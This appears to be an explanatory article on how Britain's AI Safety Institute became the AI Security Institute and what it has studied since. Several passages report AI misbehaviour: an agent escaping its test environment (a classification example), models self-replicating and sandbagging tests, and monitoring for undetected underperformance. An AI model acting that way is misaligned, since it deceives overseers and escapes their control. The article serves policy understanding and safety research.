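# From "AI safety" to "AI security": how governments and companies renamed their work on AI risk

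## What AI safety and AI security mean

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI security is protection against hostile actors who attack AI systems or use them to attack others. The two overlap and many writers swap the words freely, but since 2025 governments have treated the choice between them as a matter of policy. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Telling whether the work changed too means knowing what each word covered beforehand, and people did not agree on that. (Chinese has a single word for both.)

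### Accidents and adversaries

Older branches of engineering separate safety from security fairly cleanly. Nuclear safety deals with accidents, and nuclear security deals with deliberate harm. Diplomats negotiated the two separately, so each has its own legal frameworks and practices for sharing information. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, report similar splits in aviation, chemistry and power grids. They describe safety work as protecting the outside world from the system, and security work as protecting the system from outsiders. Safety engineers also plan mostly for faults and bad luck, while security engineers plan for an opponent.

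Past failure rates help engineers much less with attacks than with accidents. Accidents of a known kind happen at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can estimate that rate from past data and decide whether it is low enough. Attackers look for a weak spot and exploit it repeatedly, so a fault that would occur by chance once in a million runs may be one they can trigger every time. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case.

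The categories still overlap. If someone hacks a driverless car and it hits a pedestrian, the break-in is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety often requires security.

AI researchers never fully adopted this division. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the broad use of "AI safety" to the mid-2000s, when the people using it wanted to protect humanity from hypothetical machines with general intelligence. Human attackers were not their main concern. As AI spread into ordinary products, some researchers extended the term to more and more harms. Others kept it narrow. The US National Science Foundation, for example, ran a grant programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defending them against adversaries. Some people in the security field treated safety as a part of security.

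In May 2024, Qi and colleagues gave a plausible account of how this causes trouble. Academics ask for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security, but don't say so. Policymakers who know the older distinction take this as a request about accidents and leave security out. A government that speaks only of "security" risks leaving out accidents instead.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

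The broad sense of "safety" has strong official backing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review written by experts with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

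Misuse and misalignment also appear in nearly every official list of AI risks. Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system, such as fraud, a cyberattack or work on a weapon. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is not settled whose intentions count, and Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

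Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues require that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, requires only that people can no longer dependably steer a model, change it or switch it off. If an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) ignored one shutdown command but stopped at the next, the incident would be relevant to the European definition but fall well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition.

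Loss of control is distinct from misalignment, although the literature often pairs them. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their control weakens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

A definition can be broad about causes, covering misuse as well as accidents, or broad about harms, covering unfairness as well as catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed the range of harms it covers while still including misuse. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition is limited to risks from the most capable general-purpose models and leaves most of those other subjects to bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel.

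### Two attempts to fix the meaning

Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Ohio State University, want the AI field to return to the engineering distinction between safety and security, which they base on intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is a system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system protects confidential information, stays uncorrupted and remains available under attack.

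They illustrate the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number S = CRC(*m*) computed from the message. Bob recomputes the checksum from the message he receives and compares the two. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, S = MAC(*m*, *k*). Bob checks this code in much the same way, but Eve cannot compute it without the key.

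Under this scheme, safety covers biased outputs, misaligned objectives and even threats to human existence, while security covers stealing a model, poisoning its training data and tricking it past its safeguards. Lin and colleagues also put deliberate misuse under security, which doesn't quite fit their definition of security as concerning attacks on the AI system. A criminal who asks a model with no safeguards a plain question and gets a useful answer has hostile intent but has not attacked the system. Intent can also be hard to read because, as Qi and colleagues point out, some users provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour out of curiosity or for fun.

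In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "AI security" for everything where cybersecurity and AI meet. Their July 2026 agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society. A decade ago, they write, the term mostly meant adversarial machine learning, such as crafting an image that fools a classifier. Their wider meaning covers guarding model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), measuring whether models make cyberattacks easier, setting security standards and using AI for cyber defence. It also covers using information-security methods to "contain and control potentially malicious AI agents".

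That last item brings part of the old safety agenda under the heading of security. Gekker and colleagues treat an AI agent as a possible insider threat, already inside the network and often holding wide permissions. They consider both an agent directed by an attacker and a model that develops misaligned objectives and works against its developers. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in a wide definition. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and another co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring agents. They disclose this interest, and the think tank RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the work.

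Gekker and colleagues also note that some recent usage extends "AI security" to AI's role in national security strategy, which they mostly leave aside. Elsewhere in the agenda, they give "AI security" as an example of a term with two meanings, protecting AI systems from cyber threats and the implications of advanced AI for national security. The two meanings can involve quite different work. Defending a hospital's chatbot against tampering is AI security in the cyber sense but seldom a matter of national strategy. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a national security matter even if nobody has attacked the model.

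### Four harms under each vocabulary

The table covers four cases: a hiring tool marks down women's applications, a criminal asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, a thief copies a company's model weights, and an agent leaves its test environment although nobody told it to. It sorts them by intent, as Lin and colleagues do; by the British government's 2023 definitions; by Gekker and colleagues' cybersecurity-based definition; and by the national security usage.

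| Harm | By intent | British definitions, 2023 | Cybersecurity-based | National security usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Safety | Safety | Outside | Outside |
| Criminal seeking weapon help | Security | Safety | Outside, unless the weapon is a cyberattack | Security |
| Stolen model weights | Security | Security | Security | Security |
| Agent leaving its test environment | Safety | Safety | Security | Security, if the threat is serious enough |

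Only the stolen weights get the same label everywhere. Even there a safety problem may follow, once the thief puts the model to use.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and used "AI security" for attacks on AI systems themselves. A criminal's request to an AI for help with a weapon was therefore a safety matter in Britain in 2023. Someone who uses "security" to mean national security would call the same request a security matter, so a government could switch terms without changing its work on this harm.

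No such swap is possible for the hiring tool. It has no attacker and poses no threat to the state, so none of the security vocabularies covers it. It counts as a safety problem only if "safety" is used broadly enough to include unfair treatment. Lin and colleagues use the word that way, and so did the British government in 2023, when it counted psychological, social and economic harms as well as physical ones.

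The agent's escape can be classed as either a safety or a security problem. Judged by intent, it is a safety failure, because nobody attacked anything, and it may be a sign of misalignment. But the methods for stopping it, such as restricted permissions and isolated networks, come from security engineering, and the network's operator sees the agent behave much like an intruder. An institute with "security" in its name can therefore reasonably study loss of control, as long as its staff count the AI itself as a possible source of the threat.

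### The two institutes as founded

The British institute opened on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team announced that April, and took over its researchers. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three jobs were running evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

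The UK government named four areas for the first evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help malicious actors with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation;
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms, manipulation, discrimination and effects on democracy;
- system safety and security, meaning how well safeguards hold up against determined attackers;
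- loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself and to adapt when people intervene.

The founding paper listed societal impacts and loss of control as two of four equal entries. That went beyond the agenda of the international summit Britain hosted the same week. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction named two focus areas for the meeting, misuse and loss of control, and acknowledged wider societal risks without making them a focus.

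The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe and had no say over whether a company released a model. The Taskforce had started with £100 million, and the government promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The American institute's founding documents were more scattered. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI, with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Two days later, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department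 of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the lead on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models".

The White House asked the institute to evaluate and mitigate dangerous capabilities, and to provide technical guidance that regulators could use on harmful algorithmic discrimination, watermarks for AI-generated content, transparency and privacy. The biased hiring tool was therefore within the American remit. The White House did not mention loss of control in describing the institute. It appears in the order's definition of the powerful models that most concerned the government, whose dangers included help with weapons, automated cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight". The definition could reasonably be read to mean that the institute should test for loss of control, but no founding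 document gave the subject its own heading, whereas the British paper did.

People argued over the American institute's scope from the start. Qi and colleagues recount that some speakers at a National AI Advisory Committee panel worried about ever wider definitions of AI safety, while others replied that safety needed them. The institute's strategy, which NIST published in May 2024, rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, more than four months before the institute was renamed.

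The 2023 documents are the baseline for assessing each later renaming. Did the government change the mandate as well as the name? Which risks were added to the official list, and which were removed? Did staff and money grow, shrink or move to other work? What has the body published since? The published work deserves the most weight, because researchers can keep testing for a risk after it is dropped from the mission statement, or stop testing for one that is still in it.

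## Britain renames its AI Safety Institute, February 2025

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. A Conservative government had founded the institute fifteen months earlier, before Kyle's Labour Party took office. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as the institute's chair. Days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

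### The announcement

The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were all forms of misuse: using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had already covered weapons and cybercrime, though it had not mentioned fraud or child sexual abuse by name.

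The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing. Among other things, it would study how to prevent abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for making such images. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that reports of this material had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which criminals used live deepfakes on a video call to pose as bank officials and stole $25 million.

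The government named several partners from defence and intelligence, including the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's technical authority on cybersecurity. The research group AI Now objected to the defence partnership. The UK government had already planned in 2023 for the institute to draw on defence and national security specialists, so the partnership was less of a change than it seemed.

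Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The 2023 plan had covered open models too, but Kyle newly emphasised the country of origin, in a speech that opened with the sudden rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said Britain could not discuss the results in public but would share them with allies.

One sentence in the press release drew most of the criticism. The institute, officials wrote, would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

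### Loss of control in the speech and the letter

The founding paper had made loss of control one of four areas for evaluation. The February 2025 press release does not mention loss of control, misalignment, or AI systems that act autonomously. Some journalists took this to mean that the institute's focus had changed. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the "potential for AI running amok", and asked Hogarth why. A reporter went further in Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, writing that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime.

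They were mistaken, though Meyer's article first appeared the evening before Kyle spoke. In Munich, Kyle said the institute's scientists were studying human control, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he said risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He said losing oversight and control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs.

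Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. In the letter, Kyle (2025) gave the same examples of risk as the press release. He closed with the speech's passage on risks from the models themselves, almost word for word, but left out the sentence that described losing control as catastrophic. He used the same passage in that day's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

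| | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Risks from the models themselves | Absent | Included | Included | Included |
| Losing control, in those terms | Absent | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Bias | Not a focus | Not for the institute's scientists to define | Not a focus; other programmes handle it | Not central; other programmes handle it |

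The speech shows that Kyle did not restore loss of control in response to criticism, although the press release and the letter alone might suggest that he did. More likely, the press release omitted it because press officers chose examples that the public would recognise, and fraud is easier to explain in a sentence than a model that evades human oversight. The omission still mattered, because far more people read coverage of a press release than read ministers' letters to committee chairs.

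In his letter, Kyle did present loss of control as one of tomorrow's risks, in contrast to the security risks of today. But the government that founded the institute had also treated that risk as remote. At the launch in 2023, it described humanity losing control of AI completely as "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

In a job advert from shortly after the renaming, the AI Security Institute listed risks "with security implications". The list closely follows the one in the press release but adds "the possibility of loss of control" at the end. The institute had widened its definition of security to include loss of control, which its founding paper had treated as a safety risk.

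### Was the focus always security?

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". In a statement that Axios (2025) published the day before the speech, he spoke of "doubling down our focus" on the most serious risks. Hogarth said the focus "from the start has been on security".

Officials were inconsistent about whether the institute's work was changing. Their press release said it *will* not focus on bias, which sounds like a decision. Kyle told the Munich audience that its scientists *are* not deciding what counts as bias, which sounds like a description of existing practice. In the written statement, he wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always" held. Dropping bias and related harms would change the institute's work only if it had previously worked on them.

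The founding documents are evidence against Hogarth's account. In 2023 the government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope", and by security it meant only protecting AI systems from attack. At the launch it promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to more severe ones. By "security", Hogarth must have meant national security.

Read that way, his claim has some support in the institute's work. Its first published test results, which the AI Security Institute lists under May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the strength of safeguards, but not bias. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, from November 2024, institute staff described a particular focus on "the gravest of risks", the kind that governments are responsible for handling.

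The AI Safety Institute's founding paper mentioned social harms, and the institute went on to work on them. While Hogarth was chair, its third progress report announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would join as a research director "to lead our societal impacts work". Ududec (2024), in *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute*, told a machine learning conference that the team had at first concentrated on building evaluations for societal impacts, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and agents. The anniversary page lists "impacts on society" among the subjects of the institute's evaluations. Meyer found that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

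Hogarth's account therefore fits the published model tests fairly well, but it describes the institute as a whole rather poorly. The institute has given the subject its own research director and grant money, so the subject is part of its work, even if weapons and cyberattacks come first.

### The institute's descriptions of itself

The institute's web pages and job adverts show that its stated mission changed before its name did. The AI Safety Institute's original government page, *About us*, still gave the founding mission of minimising surprise. By November 2024, three months before the renaming, the mission was to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". Recruiters were still using that wording after the institute had dropped "Safety" from its name.

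The AI Security Institute now aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is closer to the second version of its mission than the first. The major change, from preventing surprise to informing governments, therefore came before the renaming. The institute removed the word "safety" from its mission some time after the renaming and did not replace it with "security".

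In some of its recruitment text, the institute seems to have simply replaced "safety" with "security". In June 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself the first state-backed organisation focused on "advancing AI safety for the public interest". In a later, undated advert, *Research Scientist, AISI*, the AI Security Institute called itself the first one dedicated to "advancing AI security for the public interest". It still listed "large-scale societal disruptions" and loss of control among the risks. It also wrote that it had built its team "in just one year", which suggests that it drafted most of the text in late 2024 and changed the word later.

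The wording on societal impacts did change. A spring 2024 advert on the job site Jobijoba gave four examples of what the institute would evaluate: damage to trust in information, psychological wellbeing and cognitive wellbeing, and "unequal outcomes". In the advert from soon after the renaming, the Societal Impacts team was still hiring under Summerfield. Its core topics were now criminal uses of AI, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or money).

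The later advert added crime and dropped unequal outcomes. This matches the announcement but may not have resulted from it. The advert's job description still calls the employer the AI Safety Institute, so the team may have narrowed its topics before Kyle's speech. Two adverts are also weak evidence of what researchers worked on.

The AI Security Institute's current website gives seven examples of its research areas. They include alignment, control and autonomy, which all bear on loss of control, as well as "societal resilience" and "human influence", meaning the use of AI to sway people's views or reduce their autonomy. Bias and discrimination are not on the list, although in 2023 bias came under societal impacts alongside manipulation, which the list still covers. The Societal Impacts team still exists and was recruiting again in June 2026.

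### The dispute over bias

Critics objected more to the institute dropping its work on bias than to its new name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government had another plan to deal with them.

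Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025) that security and transparency support each other. He thought that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would end up deciding by themselves.

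Kyle's department replied that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear", and that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The claim about bias is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, where the list of areas for early testing is titled "Evaluation priorities" and includes bias and discrimination. It would have been more accurate to say that bias had never featured much in the institute's published tests.

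The department was right about freedom of speech, which was not one of the four areas, so it is odd that ministers ruled it out. The nearest subjects in the 2023 plans were disinformation, manipulation and trust in institutions. Ministers did not explain the phrase, but they may have wanted to reassure people who see government work on disinformation as a step towards censorship.

The founding paper gave the institute the job of measuring biased outputs from advanced models. Kyle said in Munich that "deciding what counts as bias" was not the institute's job because its staff were scientists, not politicians, but no one had proposed that it should do this. He had a point, since someone has to choose a standard of fairness before bias can be measured, and that choice goes beyond science. But studying manipulation and psychological harm also requires choosing a standard, and the institute went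 on studying those.

On 24 February, Kyle partly answered Birtwistle's question about another plan. In the letter and the written statement, he assigned work on bias to his wider department. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

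Both programmes deal with bias, but neither clearly replaces what the institute had planned. In 2023 the government intended to use the institute's access to AI companies to test the most advanced models for bias before and after release. Kyle did not say that anyone else would take over that testing. A maker of hiring software might get help to make its product fairer while no public body checked the underlying model for bias.

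### Why the government changed the name

People offered three main explanations at the time. They are compatible, and the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

Several news organisations interpreted the renaming as an attempt to move closer to Washington. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its approach "to better align with the US". Axios reported the renaming alongside a speech in Paris that week by the American vice president, JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. It also noted that members of Congress wanted to rename the American institute. A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

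Meyer made the fullest case, arguing that Britain was "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. He cited Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration, Trump's repeal of President Biden's order on AI, and the similar tone of Kyle's and Vance's remarks. All of this evidence comes from timing and resemblance. None of these reports quotes a minister or official giving American opinion as a reason for the new name. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that Britain denied its decision had to do with aligning with the United States, though the denial seems to concern the Paris declaration rather than the new name.

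Kyle's speech also fits the theory only in part. He warned an audience of defence officials that losing control of AI would be catastrophic, which he probably wouldn't have done if he only wanted to copy Vance. The American mood explains the choice of the word "security", and perhaps the disclaimer about free speech, better than it explains the institute's research.

The second explanation, economic growth, came from the government. Kyle called AI a technology "to supercharge, not suppress", and presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The press release has growth in its title, and officials used it to announce an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services. Kyle reasoned that businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, so work on its risks helps the economy. Given Birtwistle's warning about public opinion, the same argument counts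 against Kyle, because biased systems also destroy trust.

Computing's reporter took the growth agenda differently, as a sign that Britain would pursue innovation without being "hobbled by regulation". The renaming could do little to bring that about, because the institute had no regulatory powers. Its legal status is better evidence of the government's approach to regulation. In November 2024, staff wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. In February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no reason to think the institute's design needed reform, though he would keep the question under review.

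The remaining explanation is that the old name misdescribed the institute's job. Kyle argued in his letter that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but cited no evidence of what the public expected. Hogarth's remark about the focus from the start also fits this explanation, as does the department's reference to a clear mandate. *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, described a "broadened role" that added fraud and child sexual abuse to the institute's existing work on existential risks, whereas others saw a narrower remit.

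Onwurah was still asking why the institute had been renamed at the same hearing in February 2026, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan replied that AI increasingly had national security implications and that the government wanted the institute to keep them in mind. He supposed that the name also helped to attract certain kinds of recruit, and mentioned that the institute's new leaders had experience of national security assessments. He warned that his account was second-hand because the decision came before his time. The transcript is also uncorrected, and neither he nor the committee's members had yet had the chance to amend it. He described an institute that "increasingly concentrated its work" on national security, whereas Hogarth had said that national security was part of its work from the start.

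## What the British institute has studied since the renaming

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the institute's work would not change under its new name. Judging by what the institute published and funded up to December 2026, the work mostly stayed the same. Research on misuse continued, and research on loss of control grew. The institute also kept studying some societal questions, but its published programme leaves out bias, which the founding paper had listed for early testing.

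### The research agenda

*Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, three months after the renaming, sets out the AI Security Institute's programme. It gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or pose threats to national security", especially risks that the most advanced models make worse. A later passage has "and" instead of "or", which would exclude widespread harm that did not threaten national security. The research areas in the agenda fit the wording with "or" better.

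| Area | What staff study | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether models help people carry out cyberattacks | Misuse |
| Dual-use science | Whether models' scientific skill could help people cause harm | Misuse |
| Criminal misuse | Whether models help with other crimes, such as embezzlement | Misuse |
| Safeguards | How well a model's protections withstand attackers | Misuse |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models could escape human control, and whether they are inclined to | Loss of control |
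| Control | How to restrict and oversee a model that may be misaligned | Loss of control |
| Alignment | How to build models that do not try to cause harm | Loss of control |
| Societal resilience | What happens as people and services come to depend on AI | Societal harm |
| Human influence | Whether AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate people | Societal harm, partly misuse |

Two more teams work on measurement. One checks the quality of the institute's tests, and the other tries to draw out a model's full ability so that tests do not understate it.

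More of the institute's research areas concern misuse than any other topic. By May 2025 the cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests, and its specialists also questioned models by hand to find the limit of the models' skill. The institute gave no details of its work on dual-use science, the most sensitive area. The criminal misuse team, which Kyle had announced at the renaming, compiled requests for help with crime, including one for a way to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. It ran the requests on several models and had another model grade how much real help each answer gave. The team acknowledged that these tests covered only text and that each was limited to a single exchange.

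Three teams study loss of control. The autonomous systems team uses hazard analysis methods from nuclear power and aviation to work out how people might lose control of an AI system, then tests whether current models have the abilities this would require. It built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and it planned to study how misaligned models are as well as what they can do. The control team studies whether developers could prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. The alignment team aims for models that would not attempt such harm, and it started with how to keep them honest.

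The alignment team's section describes some of the institute's work furthest from ordinary cybersecurity. The team's plans extend beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, to superintelligence. Its members wrote that there are "no known reliable methods" for stopping sufficiently capable systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm.

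Most of this programme builds on work from before the renaming. In autumn 2024 the institute's *AISI Research* page listed cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, safeguards, "foundational safety" and societal resilience. Criminal misuse is clearly new. Alignment and control, which presumably came under foundational safety then, have since become named areas with their own plans.

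Kyle's promise was still a little too strong. Staff wrote in the agenda that they had "evolved and sharpened" the programme over time, partly in response to government priorities. Adam Beaumont, who became director in 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" (Beaumont, 2025).

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research on misalignment. It opened a fund for researchers around the world on 30 July 2025, according to The Alignment Project's *How to apply*. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. These match the institute's own work on control and alignment. Diplomats use "collective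 security" for alliances between states, so the organisers were extending the language of security to machines that act on their own.

The Alignment Project started with £15 million. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences among its first backers. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others. That brought the total to over £27 million for about 60 projects. The fund offers each project up to £1 million.

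OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, therefore supplied about a fifth of the money. The grants go to outside researchers and do not pay for those tests, so the conflict of interest is limited. Still, the institute is a public body that now depends on companies it examines for part of the funding for its largest published effort on loss of control.

It is less clear whether the funding will continue. When the AI Security Institute described the first awards, it promised to take applications for another round in summer 2026. But on its application page, The Alignment Project says only that applications may reopen.

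### Two years of test results

On 18 December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first overview of its findings, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. The UK government wanted it to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (UK government, 2025). The main results show how quickly the models improved.

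| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models can complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts holding PhDs | About 40% worse, 2022 | Up to 60% better, 2025 |
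| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

(The task lengths are estimates of how long a human expert would need.)

Staff also tested whether models give beginners real help. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

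Safeguards against this kind of misuse had improved, though unevenly. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one leading model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. The institute's experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Protections on other subjects were often much weaker, and more capable models did not reliably have better safeguards.

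A separate chapter covers loss of control. Staff wrote that, in the worst case, unintended behaviour could lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible" loss of control over advanced AI. They concentrated on two abilities that could contribute to it, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Models did best on the early stages of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later stages, and staff thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

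Some models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when researchers told them to. To see whether any did so unprompted, staff used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests. They found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. This is mildly reassuring, but staff pointed out that a model could have held back in a way the monitor couldn't detect.

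These results cover models released up to October 2025, and progress has since sped up. In the overview, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports, based on the institute's figures, that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026 and that the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

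The AI Security Institute has kept publishing on both misuse and control. In May 2026 it issued a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It has also published cyber tests of individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared open and closed models on cyber skills and found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute now discusses at least these cyber results in public, although Kyle, who wanted it to test models from any country, had said that Britain could not do so.

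### Persuasion and other societal questions

Persuasion is the clearest example of a societal question that the institute kept studying after the renaming. It ran large experiments, published in *Science*, on whether chatbots can change people's political views. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue before and after discussing it with an AI model, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group.

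They also tried to find out what makes a model persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, they took open models of different sizes and gave them all the same additional training. They then trained some models specifically to persuade, and varied the instructions that told models how to argue. As the AI Security Institute summarises the results:

- Larger models were more persuasive.
- Training a model to persuade had more effect than making it larger, and small open models with this training could rival much larger commercial ones.
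- The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts that could be checked.
- That instruction also made the models' claims less accurate, as did training for persuasion.

The effect of size on accuracy was less consistent. Among the open models that the researchers had trained, larger ones were more accurate, but some of the newest commercial models were only about as accurate as much smaller ones.

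The second result matters most for policy. Because training can substitute for size, many more people could build a persuasive model, including people no government is watching. Concentrating on the few companies that can afford the largest models would be enough only if persuasive power came mainly from size.

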